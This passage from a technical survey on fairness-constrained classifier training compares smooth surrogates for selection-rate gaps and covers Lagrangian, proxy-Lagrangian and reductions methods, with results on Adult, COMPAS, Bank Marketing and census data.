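The linear, hinge and log-sigmoid surrogates have no upper limit, so one extreme score can outweigh many ordinary ones. If the approved applicant in B had a score of 9 instead of 3, the decisions would be the same and A would still be 50 points ahead, but the linear gap would be −1.5, as if B were the favoured group. A penalty on the size of this gap would push the scores in A up and those in B down, which is the wrong direction. The sigmoid gap at $w=1$ would barely move, from 0.12 to 0.11.

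To check how common such people are, Yao and colleagues trained logistic regression models on three standard datasets, with and without a covariance constraint, and counted the test cases that a box plot marks as outliers. These made up 7.61% of the cases in Adult (US census records, used to predict who earns more than $50,000), 5.12% in COMPAS (criminal defendants, used to predict reoffending) and 0.82% in Bank Marketing (bank customers, used to predict who opens a term deposit). The models gave a positive prediction to almost all of them.

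The extreme scores also make results unstable. A smooth gap built from a curve between 0 and 1 always lies between −1 and 1, but a gap built from an unbounded curve has no such limit, and its value can depend heavily on whether a few people are in the training set.

Yao and colleagues then compared the surrogates as penalties for a linear classifier. The groups were men and women in Adult, Black and white defendants in COMPAS, and customers aged 25 to 60 and everyone else in Bank Marketing. They trained on 70% of each dataset, used 5% to choose settings and tested on the other 25%. For the general sigmoid, they chose a steepness of 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 based on the gap on the 5% set. The table gives the average gap in selection rates on the test data, in percentage points, with its standard deviation.

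| Surrogate | Adult | Bank Marketing | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 18.2 ± 1.8 | 19.2 ± 0.3 | 28.1 ± 3.5 |
| Linear | 6.0 ± 2.0 | 3.7 ± 4.1 | 3.9 ± 2.2 |
| Hinge | 5.1 ± 2.5 | 3.5 ± 3.7 | 3.3 ± 2.1 |
| Log-sigmoid | 5.2 ± 2.5 | 4.3 ± 3.8 | 3.9 ± 2.1 |
| Sigmoid, $w=1$ | 3.3 ± 1.1 | 2.1 ± 4.4 | 3.4 ± 1.3 |
| General sigmoid | 2.9 ± 1.0 | 1.4 ± 3.1 | 3.0 ± 1.8 |

Every surrogate, including the linear one, removed at least two thirds of the gap. Accuracy fell from 83.8% to between 80.2% and 81.0% on Adult, by about 2 points on Bank Marketing, and by 3 to 4 points on COMPAS. The bounded surrogates did clearly better than the unbounded ones only on Adult, where outliers were most common.

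The case for adjusting the steepness is weaker. The general sigmoid beat the ordinary one by 0.4 to 0.7 points, well within the standard deviations. The choice of steepness was also noisy because the 5% sample contains few people outside the 25–60 age range. Only about 2,000 of the 41,188 bank customers are outside it, so the sample includes about 100 of them, and a selection rate of 20% among 100 people has a standard error of 4 points.

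Yao and colleagues offer a second remedy, the balanced surrogate, which works with any $\phi$ and multiplies it by a factor $\lambda_B$ in one group. They choose the factor so that the smooth gap equals the true gap, retrain, and repeat until the factor stops changing. For the eight applicants with a sigmoid of $w=1$, solving $0.56 - 0.44\lambda_B = 0.50$ gives a factor of about 0.14.

This narrowed the gaps that the unbounded surrogates left on Adult, from 6.0 points to 5.3 for the linear one and from 5.1 to 4.2 for the hinge, but slightly widened the gaps for the two sigmoids, to 3.7 points each. It also fails in the extreme case above. With a score of 9 in group B, the linear surrogate requires $0 - 1.5\lambda_B = 0.50$, so the factor is negative, and the algorithm resets it to 1 and continues without a correction.

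Balancing group sizes in the training data, by dropping members of the larger group or repeating members of the smaller one, also reduced the gaps but sometimes lowered accuracy.

### When a zero smooth gap hides a large true gap

The strongest evidence against the linear surrogate came earlier, in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair* (Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg, 2020). The paper's simplest objection is that the surrogate ignores the model's constant term. Adding the same number to every score changes both group means equally, so their difference stays the same. In the first section's example, shifting all eight applicants' scores together can reverse the true gap, but the linear gap stays at zero.

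They also showed that the surrogate gets worse as models get more flexible. They trained classifiers with the linear gap constrained to zero, using either a linear model or a more flexible one with a radial basis function kernel, which can draw curved boundaries. The results below are test-set averages over ten runs. The classifiers predict smiling from descriptions of celebrity photographs in CelebA and income in the other two datasets, and the groups are men and women.

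| Data and model | Linear gap | True gap | True gap without constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, linear | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| CelebA, flexible | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Adult, linear | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| Adult, flexible | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Dutch census, linear | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| Dutch census, flexible | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.16 |

On CelebA, the model satisfied the constraint almost perfectly, but most of the disparity remained. On Adult, the linear model reached a gap of zero only by predicting a low income for everyone. The flexible model closed the linear gap but hardly changed the true gap.

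A flexible model can equalise two groups' mean scores by changing a few people's scores a great deal and leaving the rest alone. This reduces accuracy only slightly, and less than other ways of equalising the means would, but it changes few decisions.

Curved surrogates did not solve the problem in Lohaus and colleagues' tests. In 2019, Wu, Zhang and Wu had proposed bounding the true gap above and below with hinge functions. For the eight applicants, these bounds are 2 and −1, although no gap can exceed 1. On the artificial data in Lohaus and colleagues' tests, no classifier could satisfy the method's constraints when the tolerance was 1.13 or less in both directions, even though a tolerance of 1 already permits every possible gap.

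Their own method, SearchFair, uses a surrogate only to guide training. It trains a model with a penalty on the signed gap, so that a heavy enough penalty favours the other group. It then measures the true gap and adjusts the penalty weight by binary search until that gap is close to zero. On CelebA with the linear model, this reduced the true gap to 0.02 and raised the error rate from 16% to 19%. The finished model's linear gap was 0.42, so a constraint on the linear gap would have ruled out this nearly fair model.

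Lohaus and colleagues first used accuracy to choose the other settings, such as how strongly to limit the model's complexity. When they used fairness instead, the linear surrogate did much better on most datasets. It still failed on CelebA with a linear model, so tuning mostly masks the weakness.

### The reply: let the true gap set the penalty

Bendekgey and Sudderth (2021), in *Scalable and Stable Surrogates for Flexible Classifiers with Fairness Constraints*, accept that a smooth gap of zero does little to guarantee a small true gap. As in SearchFair, they penalise the signed gap and raise the penalty weight $\lambda$ until the true gap is within tolerance, regardless of the smooth gap. They argue that the surrogate's stability as $\lambda$ increases is what matters, and that the linear surrogate is not stable.

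In one test, they trained a logistic regression on artificial data. Without a penalty, its accuracy was 0.89 and the gap was 0.33. The linear surrogate and one of their own surrogates each reduced the gap to 0.03 and the accuracy to 0.74. They then added one person with extreme features, whom the original model already classified correctly. With the linear surrogate, accuracy fell to 0.53, close to chance, while accuracy with their own surrogate did not change.

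They also proved that, above a certain penalty weight, the objective with the linear surrogate has no minimum. Suppose there are 500 applicants in each group, and 30 in A and 10 in B share an occupation. Ten of these 40 repaid. Each time the model's weight on that occupation falls by 1, the mean score falls by 0.06 in A and 0.02 in B, so the signed linear gap falls by 0.04. Once the ten repayers have very low scores, each further step adds about 1 to the log loss of each, or 0.01 to the average over all 1,000 applicants. If $\lambda$ is above $0.01/0.04 = 0.25$, every step lowers the sum of loss and penalty, so the occupation's weight can fall towards minus infinity. The true gap shrinks very little, because the occupation covers only 40 people.

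On Adult, the critical weight was about 0.066, and the feature responsible was work in protective services, which applies to 4% of the people in the dataset. The average log loss became enormous but accuracy barely changed, so an analyst who checked only accuracy would have missed the failure.

Neural networks are even more vulnerable because they can learn such a feature. When Bendekgey and Sudderth trained a network from scratch on the CelebA photographs, the linear surrogate failed almost immediately, with log-likelihoods about 1,000 times worse than those of the alternatives. Networks that started from pretrained weights were less affected.

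They recommend three replacements:

- **The log-sigmoid difference** uses $\log(1+e^s)$, which is also the log loss of a person whose true outcome is 0. For false positive rates, the penalty therefore amounts to reweighting the non-repayers. If non-repayers in each group make up a quarter of all applicants and $\lambda$ is 0.1, those in the favoured group get a weight of 1.4 and those in the other group 0.6. No weight is negative as long as $\lambda$ is at most a quarter, so training cannot run away.
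- **The log-sigmoid sum** rewrites the gap as the approval rate in A plus the refusal rate in B minus 1, then replaces each rate with a smooth function that is always at least as large. A small value guarantees a small gap in A's favour, but the bound is loose. For the eight applicants it is 1.88, against a true gap of 0.50.
- **The sigmoid** is bounded, so it cannot run away at any penalty weight.

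On small tabular datasets, all three performed about as well as existing methods. On photographs and Yelp reviews, they were more stable and more accurate than the linear surrogate. The log-sigmoid difference had the best results overall, although it has the weakest guarantee. The sum gave worse probabilities, perhaps because it penalises confident predictions, and the sigmoid was slightly less accurate on the large datasets. Since the log-sigmoid difference is a form of reweighting, it may lose its effect once a network fits its training data perfectly (see the previous section).

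Their criticism of SearchFair has two parts. First, the search needs two penalty weights, one favouring each group, and with a linear surrogate the breakdown can come before the true gap changes sign. This does not apply to the hinge bounds that Lohaus and colleagues used in their experiments, which cannot fall without limit. The second part applies to the hinge bounds too. The search relies on the gap changing smoothly with the penalty weight, which Lohaus and colleagues proved only for convex problems. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, and SearchFair lost a lot of accuracy on photographs of faces when it used a simpler model instead.

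The linear surrogate can be useful, but it can also make training diverge. Take a very flexible model that knows each applicant's group, and let $\eta$ be the applicant's true chance of repaying. With log loss and a signed linear penalty that adds $c$ times the score for members of A and subtracts it for members of B, the best predicted probability is $\eta - c$ in A and $\eta + c$ in B. If $c = 0.1$ and the lender approves applicants whose predicted probability is above 50%, it approves those in A whose true chance of repaying is above 60% and those in B whose chance is above 40%. An exact penalty on the selection rates also leads to a separate cutoff for each group, so the linear surrogate gives the right kind of decision. But for an applicant in A with a 5% chance of repaying, the formula gives a probability of −5%. No score can produce that, so training keeps lowering the score without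 limit.

Song and colleagues turned this kind of reasoning into a general test for when minimising a smooth objective, with unlimited data, gives the same decisions as minimising the exact one. The test depends jointly on the slopes of the loss and the fairness surrogate at a score of zero, so a surrogate that passes with one loss may fail with another. They confirm that suitable pairs exist for the logistic, hinge and exponential losses, and that the penalty weight affects whether the problem has a proper solution. The result assumes unlimited data and an unrestricted choice of model, so it does not predict how large the gap will be for a particular network trained on a few thousand people.

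### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent work mostly uses steep sigmoids. Khatti, Robinson and Curtis (2025), in *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates*, compared a sigmoid with a ramp with rounded corners. They trained models on Adult and on a dataset of law students, requiring each group's selection rate to be at least a chosen fraction of the other's, then checked what fraction the hard decisions achieved.

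The plain rounded ramp came close to the target, but the plain sigmoid fell far short. With a steepness of 50, both matched it tightly. The plain sigmoid did poorly partly because the models output probabilities. With a threshold of 0.5, its input lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so its output can vary only from 0.38 to 0.62. The ratio between two groups' averages therefore can't fall below 0.61, and requiring a ratio of at least 0.6 has no effect, however unequal the decisions are. Near the threshold, a steepness of 50 on the probability corresponds to about 12 on the score.

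Khatti and colleagues report that the steeper curves did not make training harder. In the main experiments, each training step used all 26,048 people in Adult or all 16,638 law students, so many people were always near the threshold. At a required ratio of 0.8, accuracy was 81.4% on Adult and 90.1% on the law data. They also found the covariance proxy hard to use for this purpose, because the analyst does not know which covariance limit corresponds to a ratio of 0.8.

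*Learning with Statistical Equality Constraints* (2025) uses a sigmoid with its steepness fixed at 8 for experiments on COMPAS. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* tested training on smooth rates without the sigmoid around the threshold, which failed in the way the theory predicts on at least one dataset built to expose the weakness. The paper fixes the decision threshold before training and centres the sigmoid on it. Any steep surrogate needs this because its gradient comes almost entirely from people close to the threshold.

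A natural compromise is to start with a gentle curve and steepen it during training. A steepness of 1 can lower an applicant's score from 1 to 0.2, where a steepness of 10 has a gradient of about 1, compared with 0.0005 at a score of 1. Khatti and colleagues and Yao and colleagues kept the steepness constant within each run, so their results do not show whether increasing it would work better.

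## Enforcing the exact rate while training on a smooth one

SearchFair and the method of Bendekgey and Sudderth both use the true gap to choose the penalty weight, but they train a new model for every weight they try. Constrained training adjusts the weight during a single run.

### A penalty weight that adjusts itself

Suppose the lender wants the lowest loss it can get with a gap of at most 0.15. Let $g(\theta)$ be the gap minus 0.15, so that the constraint is $g(\theta) \le 0$. The Lagrangian adds the constraint to the training loss $\ell$:

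$$L(\theta, \lambda) = \ell(\theta) + \lambda\, g(\theta).$$

The number $\lambda$, called a Lagrange multiplier, is a penalty weight that changes as training goes on. Two updates alternate. Gradient descent moves the parameters $\theta$ to lower $L$, and then the multiplier moves by

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\, g(\theta)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. While the gap is above 0.15, $\lambda$ rises and the penalty gets heavier. Once the gap is below 0.15, $\lambda$ falls again, but never below zero. A lender with several requirements uses one multiplier for each.

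The lender now chooses a tolerance instead of a penalty weight. *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints* (Cotter, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) reports that this was easier for practitioners at Google, because a constraint's meaning doesn't change when others are added. Penalty weights interact, so adding one requirement can mean retuning the rest.

### Only one of the two updates needs a gradient

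The Lagrangian has the zero-gradient problem described in the first section. The usual fix is to replace the gap with a surrogate throughout, but then training enforces the constraint on the surrogate rather than on the gap itself.

Cotter and colleagues noticed that only the model update needs a surrogate. The slope of $L$ with respect to $\lambda$ is $g(\theta)$, the gap minus the tolerance, which a computer can find by counting decisions.

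One step on the eight applicants shows the difference. Their sigmoid gap is 0.12 and their true gap is 0.50. Suppose $\lambda$ starts at zero and the step size is 0.1.

| Gap used to update the multiplier | Gap minus tolerance | New $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 0.12 − 0.15 = −0.03 | 0 |
| Exact | 0.50 − 0.15 = 0.35 | 0.035 |

With the sigmoid in both updates, the constraint looks satisfied, so the penalty stays at zero and the lender ends up with a 50-point gap. If the $\lambda$ update uses the exact gap instead, $\lambda$ grows by 0.035 per round while the decisions stay the same. For a repayer in A with a score of 1, the log loss pushes the score up with a slope of 0.034, and the penalty pushes it down with a slope of $0.049\lambda$. If the scores have barely moved, the penalty outweighs the log loss after about 20 rounds.

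The multiplier keeps growing until the counted gap is within the tolerance, even if the sigmoid gap has already reached zero. The penalty in the previous section stopped working once the sigmoid gap reached zero.

The distinction matters most when a rule refers to actual decisions. Cotter and colleagues give the example of an "80% rule" from a 1995 US housing law, which requires 80% of all positive decisions to go to one group. This rule is different from the four-fifths rule for selection rates, which a later section covers.

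### The full algorithm

The simple multiplier update above has no proof behind it when the two updates use different functions. The version with a proof, the proxy-Lagrangian, also puts a weight $\lambda_0$ on the loss, and all the weights are non-negative and sum to 1. With $m$ constraints $g_1, \dots, g_m$ and surrogates $\tilde g_1, \dots, \tilde g_m$, the two functions are

$$L_\theta(\theta,\lambda) = \lambda_0\, \ell(\theta) + \sum_{i=1}^m \lambda_i\, \tilde g_i(\theta), \qquad L_\lambda(\theta,\lambda) = \sum_{i=1}^m \lambda_i\, g_i(\theta).$$

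The model update lowers $L_\theta$, which contains only smooth functions. The weight update raises $L_\lambda$, which contains only exact rates. The algorithm keeps a square table $M$ with one row and one column for the loss and for each constraint. Every column sums to 1, and all entries start out equal. Each round has four steps:

1. Find the weights $\lambda$ that the table leaves unchanged, meaning $M\lambda = \lambda$.
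2. Count the current model's decisions to get each $g_i$, and save the model.
3. Take a gradient step on $L_\theta$ using a random batch.
4. Multiply the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ of $M$ by $e^{\eta g_i \lambda_j}$, with $g_0 = 0$ for the loss, and rescale each column to sum to 1.

For the eight applicants, one constraint limits A to at most 15 points ahead of B, and the other limits B to at most 15 points ahead of A. Their values are $0.50 - 0.15 = 0.35$ and $-0.50 - 0.15 = -0.65$. All three weights start at 1/3. With a step size of 1, the rows of the table are multiplied by 1, 1.12 and 0.81, and after rescaling the weights are 0.341 for the loss, 0.384 for the first constraint, which is violated, and 0.275 for the second.

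### What the theory guarantees

At the end of training, the lender draws one of the saved models at random for each applicant. The probability of drawing the model from round $t$ is proportional to that round's loss weight, $\lambda_0^{(t)}$.

The table $M$ is there to make the weights hard to improve in hindsight. After $T$ rounds, no fixed rule of the form "move all the weight on item $j$ to item $i$" would have raised the average of $L_\lambda$ by more than a small error $\varepsilon$. Take the rule that moves the weight on the loss to constraint $i$. In round $t$ it changes $L_\lambda$ by $\lambda_0^{(t)} g_i(\theta^{(t)})$, so

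$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lambda_0^{(t)}\, g_i(\theta^{(t)}) \le \varepsilon.$$

Dividing by the average loss weight $\bar\lambda_0$ turns the left side into the average of $g_i$ over the random draw. The lender's expected gap in actual decisions therefore exceeds the tolerance by at most $\varepsilon/\bar\lambda_0$. Quadrupling the number of rounds halves the error $\varepsilon$.

The guarantee on accuracy is weaker. The mixture's loss is close to that of the best model that satisfies the surrogate constraints, and far fewer models may satisfy these than satisfy the exact ones. Cotter and colleagues say that this guarantee is no better than the one for using the surrogate in both updates.

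The proof also requires each surrogate to be an upper bound on the exact constraint. The sigmoid is not one, since its value of 0.12 is below the exact value of 0.50. The hinge is an upper bound, and it limits A's approval rate and B's refusal rate to at most 1.5 each, so the gap is at most $1.5 + 1.5 - 1 = 2$.

However, the hinge can make the accuracy guarantee empty. For any score $s$, $\max(0, 1+s) + \max(0, 1-s)$ is at least 2. Adding the two hinge constraints, one for each direction, therefore shows that no model can satisfy both unless the tolerance is at least 1, which every model already meets on the exact rate. With a smaller tolerance, there is no model to compare the mixture with, and the theorem no longer keeps $\bar\lambda_0$ away from zero, so the lender has to check during training that $\bar\lambda_0$ has not fallen to nearly zero. A surrogate that levels off at 1 avoids the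 problem but is not convex.

The proof for gradient descent needs a convex loss and convex surrogates, although the exact rates can have any shape. For neural networks, the theory instead assumes an idealised optimiser that finds a nearly best model for any weighting of the loss and constraints, which ordinary training is not guaranteed to do.

### Results with exact and smooth multipliers

Cotter and colleagues trained linear models on the Adult census data, using the hinge as the surrogate. In each of four groups (women, men, Black people and white people), the share of high earners that the model identified had to be at least 95% of the share it identified overall. The results below are for test data.

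| Method | Error | Women, relative to all | Black people, relative to all |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 14.2% | 89.5% | 81.6% |
| Hinge in both updates | 15.5% | 106% | 111% |
| Hinge for the model, exact rate for the weights | 14.2% | 94.4% | 94.9% |

The hinge alone overshot the target because it stays large long after the true rates have met the requirement, and the overshoot reduced accuracy. With exact rates, the model came close to the target with no visible loss of accuracy.

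In their longer paper, Cotter and colleagues ran experiments on seven datasets, four of them from Google products. They also tried the simple multiplier update from the start of this section, with the exact gap. On the training data, that version had a lower error than the hinge on six of the seven datasets, and it never violated the constraints more than the hinge did. Results on new data were mixed. In a task that matches business listings, the model had to find at least 95% of the true matches in each of 16 countries, among other constraints. The hinge version had a 25.4% error rate and missed its worst constraint by 2.8 points, while the exact version had a 20.6% error rate and missed by 7.5 points. Cotter and colleagues call the question of which is better in practice "inconclusive", but still advise against using the surrogate in both updates.

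They found little evidence that the table $M$ is worth using. The simple update usually violated the constraints slightly less on new data but made slightly more errors. The exception was a classifier of map searches, where the full algorithm did better on both.

### Living with a mixture of models

The random draw is sometimes needed because no single model is adequate. For example, shifting all eight applicants' scores together closes the gap only if the lender refuses or approves everybody. Suppose the lender instead subtracts 2 from every score with probability 2/3 and leaves the scores alone with probability 1/3. On average, it then approves 25% of each group and 67% of its decisions are correct, compared with 50% if it refuses everybody.

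A mixture of thousands of neural networks would be impractical. Cotter and colleagues proved that $m+1$ models are enough for $m$ constraints. After training, they compute the loss and the exact constraints of every saved model, then solve a linear program for the probabilities that give the lowest average loss within the constraints. The program always has a solution that uses at most one more model than there are binding constraints. In the example, one constraint binds, so two models suffice. On Adult, this step reduced 100 models to three and also lowered the error.

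Even so, a lender has to store several models, the system is harder to test, and two identical applicants can get different answers. As Cotter and colleagues admit, people may find such a procedure less fair even when it improves the fairness statistics. There are several ways to get back to one model:

- **Pick the best saved model.** The longer paper ranks the saved models by loss and by worst violation, and takes the one whose worse rank is best. For the full algorithm, this model was never worse than the mixture on both measures. Taking the last model is riskier, since the loss and the violations can oscillate during training. It was worse than the best one on four of the seven datasets.
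- **Fix the weights and train once more.** *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) averages the multipliers over the run and then trains a single model with them. This can cost some accuracy or break the constraint slightly.
- **Turn the random draw into a fixed rule.** The lender could compute the "random" number from the applicant's own file, so that the same file always gets the same answer. But *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* (2022) points out that an earlier construction of this kind, which kept the overall rates, typically gave similar people very different predictions.

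How much a single model loses depends on how many people share the same predicted probability. *Optimal Binary Classification Beyond Accuracy* (2021) shows that randomised classifiers can beat deterministic ones when many do. If 40% of applicants have identical predictions, a threshold must approve all of them or none, while a randomised rule can approve half. The advantage of randomising mostly disappears when few people share a score, which fits the good results for the best saved model.

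### Constraints overfit

The guarantee covers only the training data, not new applicants. On Adult, the mixture met the 95% requirement exactly in training but missed it by up to 0.6 points on test data. In the longer paper, the full algorithm cut the worst violation on the same dataset from 8.0 points to 1.8 in training, but on test data the violation was 5.6 points, the same as with no constraint. The training set had only 345 Black high earners and the test set 179. With 179 people, the standard error of a rate can be as high as 3.7 points, so the test set was also too small to show much.

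The simplest remedy is to aim for a tighter tolerance than the one required. Suppose each group has 500 training examples and the selection rates are near 30%. The standard error of the gap is then about 2.9 points. A model that sits exactly at a gap of 15 points in training will exceed it on the wider population about half the time, even if training adds no overfitting of its own. Aiming for 10 points would bring that down to about 5%. Cotter and colleagues recommend planning for this, and add two warnings about how to write the constraint:

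- A ratio can backfire. If every group's false positive rate may be at most 125% of the overall rate, training can loosen the constraint by raising the overall rate.
- Comparing each group with everybody is safer than comparing pairs of groups, because small datasets make both overfitting and degenerate solutions more likely.

The other remedy uses separate data. Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints*, split the training set in two. One half trains the model, and the exact rates on the other half set the multipliers. A neural network can memorise the first half, but the second half influences it only through $m$ numbers. With $n$ examples in the second half, the constraints on new data differ from those on the second half by an amount of order

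$$\sqrt{\frac{m \ln(1/\epsilon) + \ln(m/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $\delta$ is the chance that the bound fails and $\epsilon$ is the accuracy of the optimiser. The size of the model does not appear in the formula.

The experiments used simulated data designed to cause overfitting and required a true positive rate of at least 97%. Splitting the data between training the model and enforcing the requirement consistently brought models closer to the requirement on new data than using all of it for both. The benefit was largest for the biggest network. Splitting also lowered accuracy slightly because the model had less data to learn from.

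*Calibrated Data-Dependent Constraints with Exact Satisfaction Guarantees* (2023) later found less benefit from splitting the data, in repeated training runs on Adult under a demographic parity constraint. The constraint held on new data only marginally more often than with plain constrained training, and the error rate varied more from run to run. The paper's own method lets the user choose how often the constraint should hold, such as 90% of the time, and it achieved the chosen frequency.

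### The reductions method

A lender can get much the same result without changing its training algorithm. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) showed that once the multipliers are fixed, the constrained problem becomes ordinary classification with a different loss for each person. Errors and approvals are both counts over people, so the penalty only changes how much each approval adds to the loss.

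Suppose groups A and B are the same size and a wrong decision has a loss of 1. The multipliers currently add 0.2 to the loss for approving someone in A and subtract 0.2 from the loss for approving someone in B.

| Applicant | Cost of refusing | Cost of approving | Label for training | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, repaid | 1 | 0.2 | approve | 0.8 |
| A, did not repay | 0 | 1.2 | refuse | 1.2 |
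| B, repaid | 1 | −0.2 | approve | 1.2 |
| B, did not repay | 0 | 0.8 | refuse | 0.8 |

The label is the decision with the lower cost, and the weight is the difference between the costs. If the adjustment exceeded 1, refusing a repayer in A would have the lower cost, and the label would flip.

The algorithm trains a classifier on these weights, counts its exact rates, raises the multipliers of the violated constraints by an exponential rule, and trains again. It returns a random draw from all the classifiers it has trained. The algorithm needs no surrogate of its own and works with any learning method that accepts weights. It needs group membership for training but not to make decisions.

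The method still uses a surrogate inside the learner. The proof assumes a learner that minimises the weighted number of errors, whereas real learners, such as logistic regression, minimise a smooth loss. Weights also lose their influence once a large neural network fits its training data perfectly, as an earlier section explained, so for such a network the multipliers may do little until they are large enough to flip labels.

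Each round also requires training a complete model. The worst-case number of rounds for demographic parity is $16B^2\ln(2K+1)/\nu^2$, where $K$ is the number of groups, $B$ caps the sum of the multipliers and $\nu$ is the accuracy of the solution. With two groups, $B = 10$ and $\nu = 0.1$, this is about 257,000 rounds, and the optimiser could still miss the constraint by 12 points. The algorithm can finish sooner, because it checks its progress each round and stops as soon as it is close enough.

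Agarwal and colleagues tested the method with logistic regression and boosted decision trees on Adult, COMPAS, law school records and a Dutch census. Within statistical uncertainty, it matched or beat all the alternatives. Kamiran and Calders's weights often left a substantial gap between groups. Choosing a threshold for each group after training removed the gap, but it sometimes caused more errors and requires knowing each applicant's group.

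They also offered a version that gives a single model. It trains one model for each value in a grid of multipliers and lets the user choose. Its test results were very close to those of the mixture. With two groups, the grid has one dimension for demographic parity. With four groups, it has three dimensions for demographic parity and six for equalised odds, which they considered too much computation. *FIFA* (2022), which combines the reductions method with a loss for imbalanced data, notes that people prefer the grid for large models because the mixture requires storing every trained model.

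*BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of information sheets on fairness methods, warns that in AIF360's version the gap between two groups can be twice the tolerance the user sets. The constraint compares each group with the overall rate, so with a tolerance of 5 points, one group can be 5 points above that rate and another 5 points below.

The original method handles yes-or-no decisions, usually with one fairness definition at a time. *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (2026) extends it to tasks with more than two classes.

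### Neural networks on census data

The first benchmark of constrained training for neural networks on real fairness problems came in 2025. Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*, used US Census data to predict who earns more than $50,000. They compared four algorithms:

- **ALM**, the augmented Lagrangian method, adds a penalty on the square of the constraint to the ordinary Lagrangian, so that the model feels some pressure before the multiplier has grown.
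- **SSL-ALM** also keeps the parameters close to a slowly moving average of their past values. It estimates the size and the slope of the constraint from different random batches, because multiplying two estimates from the same batch gives a biased result.
- **Stochastic Ghost** solves a small optimisation problem at each step to find a direction that lowers the loss while respecting a straight-line approximation of the constraint. It does this on four batches of different sizes and combines the answers.
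- **Switching Subgradient** has no multiplier. It measures the constraint on a batch, and takes a step to reduce the violation if there is one and a step to reduce the loss if there is not.

The main test used data on 17,917 people in Oklahoma, divided into white and non-white. The network had two hidden layers. All four algorithms limited the difference between the groups' average log losses, not the difference between their rates. The baselines were ordinary training and training with a penalty from the fairret library. The table gives test-set averages over ten runs. For two groups, the benchmark's fairness measures are half the usual gaps, so the figures here are doubled.

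| Method | Gap in selection rates | Average gap in true and false positive rates | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 19.6 points | 31.0 points | 20.9% |
| fairret penalty | 18.2 | 28.2 | 21.1% |
| SSL-ALM | 16.6 | 21.6 | 22.3% |
| ALM | 11.6 | 22.8 | 24.4% |
| Stochastic Ghost | 17.2 | 24.6 | 23.9% |
| Switching Subgradient | 20.6 | 33.6 | 21.2% |

Kliachkin and colleagues consider ALM and SSL-ALM the best compromise, but no method came close to equal rates. The error rates varied by 0.7 to 2 points between runs, so the smaller differences in accuracy mean little.

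Switching Subgradient satisfied the constraint on the losses better than any other method, yet its gaps in rates were as large as those of ordinary training. Kliachkin and colleagues attribute this to their settings, which favoured the loss over the constraint, but that is hard to reconcile with how well the method met the constraint. A simpler explanation is that equal losses do not imply equal rates, as in the earlier example of two groups with a loss of 0.325.

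The second test divided people in Virginia into five groups by marital status. Ordinary training left the widowed, divorced and never-married groups outside the limit. A fixed penalty on the differences in loss brought all five groups within the limit in training, but the divorced group exceeded it on the test data. The three constrained algorithms stayed within the limits with similar losses. Their main advantage was easier tuning. Results with the fixed penalty depended heavily on its weight, which took preliminary runs to find, while the constrained algorithms, SSL-ALM in particular, were less sensitive to their settings.

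None of these algorithms has a proof that covers neural networks trained with constraints estimated from random batches, and Kliachkin and colleagues found no algorithm that has one.

### Software

For the reductions method, a lender can use Fairlearn, which grew out of Agarwal and colleagues' code, or AIF360. Cotter and colleagues released their algorithms for TensorFlow. For PyTorch, more recent options include Cooper, a 2025 library built around Lagrangian methods, and humancompatible.train, which contains SSL-ALM and Switching Subgradient. In *humancompatible.train*, Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2025) write that the field still lacks a standard tool, that CHOP, an older package, is no longer actively maintained, and that GeoTorch handles only constraints that confine the parameters to particular smooth surfaces.

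Training with humancompatible.train looks much like ordinary training, with one command to update the model and another to update the multipliers. In a test on 46,144 people in Virginia, each marital group's selection rate had to be within 5 points of the overall rate, so two groups could differ by up to 10 points. Both algorithms tested stayed within the bounds in one-minute runs on a laptop, and SSL-ALM lowered the loss faster. Kliachkin and colleagues computed the rates with fairret, whose functions are differentiable, so the bounds seem to have applied to smooth rates rather than to counted decisions.

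## Training with soft group membership

The training methods described so far require each person's group label. A lender that estimates race from surnames and addresses has only a membership probability for each borrower. It could sort borrowers into groups by applying a threshold to these probabilities and train as before, or it could use the probabilities directly in training, as soft group membership.

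### Fractional losses and rates

Let $w_{ij}$ be the weight of person $i$ in group $j$, with each person's weights summing to 1. If $\ell_i$ is the person's loss, the loss of group $j$ is

$$L_j = \frac{\sum_i w_{ij}\,\ell_i}{\sum_i w_{ij}}.$$

Replacing $\ell_i$ with the decision (1 or 0) gives the weighted selection rate from the earlier sections. Suppose a lender has three applicants:

| Applicant | Weight in A | Weight in B | Log loss | Decision |
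|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | approve |
| Second | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | approve |
| Third | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.4 | refuse |

The weights in each group add up to 1.5. The loss is $(0.16 + 0.30 + 0.14)/1.5 = 0.40$ in A and $(0.04 + 0.20 + 1.26)/1.5 = 1.00$ in B. The selection rates are $1.4/1.5 = 93\%$ in A and $0.6/1.5 = 40\%$ in B. A membership threshold of 0.5 would put the first two applicants in A and the third in B. The losses would then be 0.35 in A and 1.40 in B, and the selection rates would be 100% and 0%.

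During training, soft group membership determines how much weight each person's loss gets. If group DRO currently gives A a weight of 0.3 and B a weight of 0.7, the three applicants' losses count for 0.25, 0.31 and 0.44 of the total. With the membership threshold, they would count for 0.15, 0.15 and 0.70. Soft membership is therefore a milder form of reweighting, and like other reweighting it matters little once a large network fits its training data perfectly. It also leaves the decision threshold in place, so a selection rate computed with soft groups still has a zero gradient and needs a surrogate.

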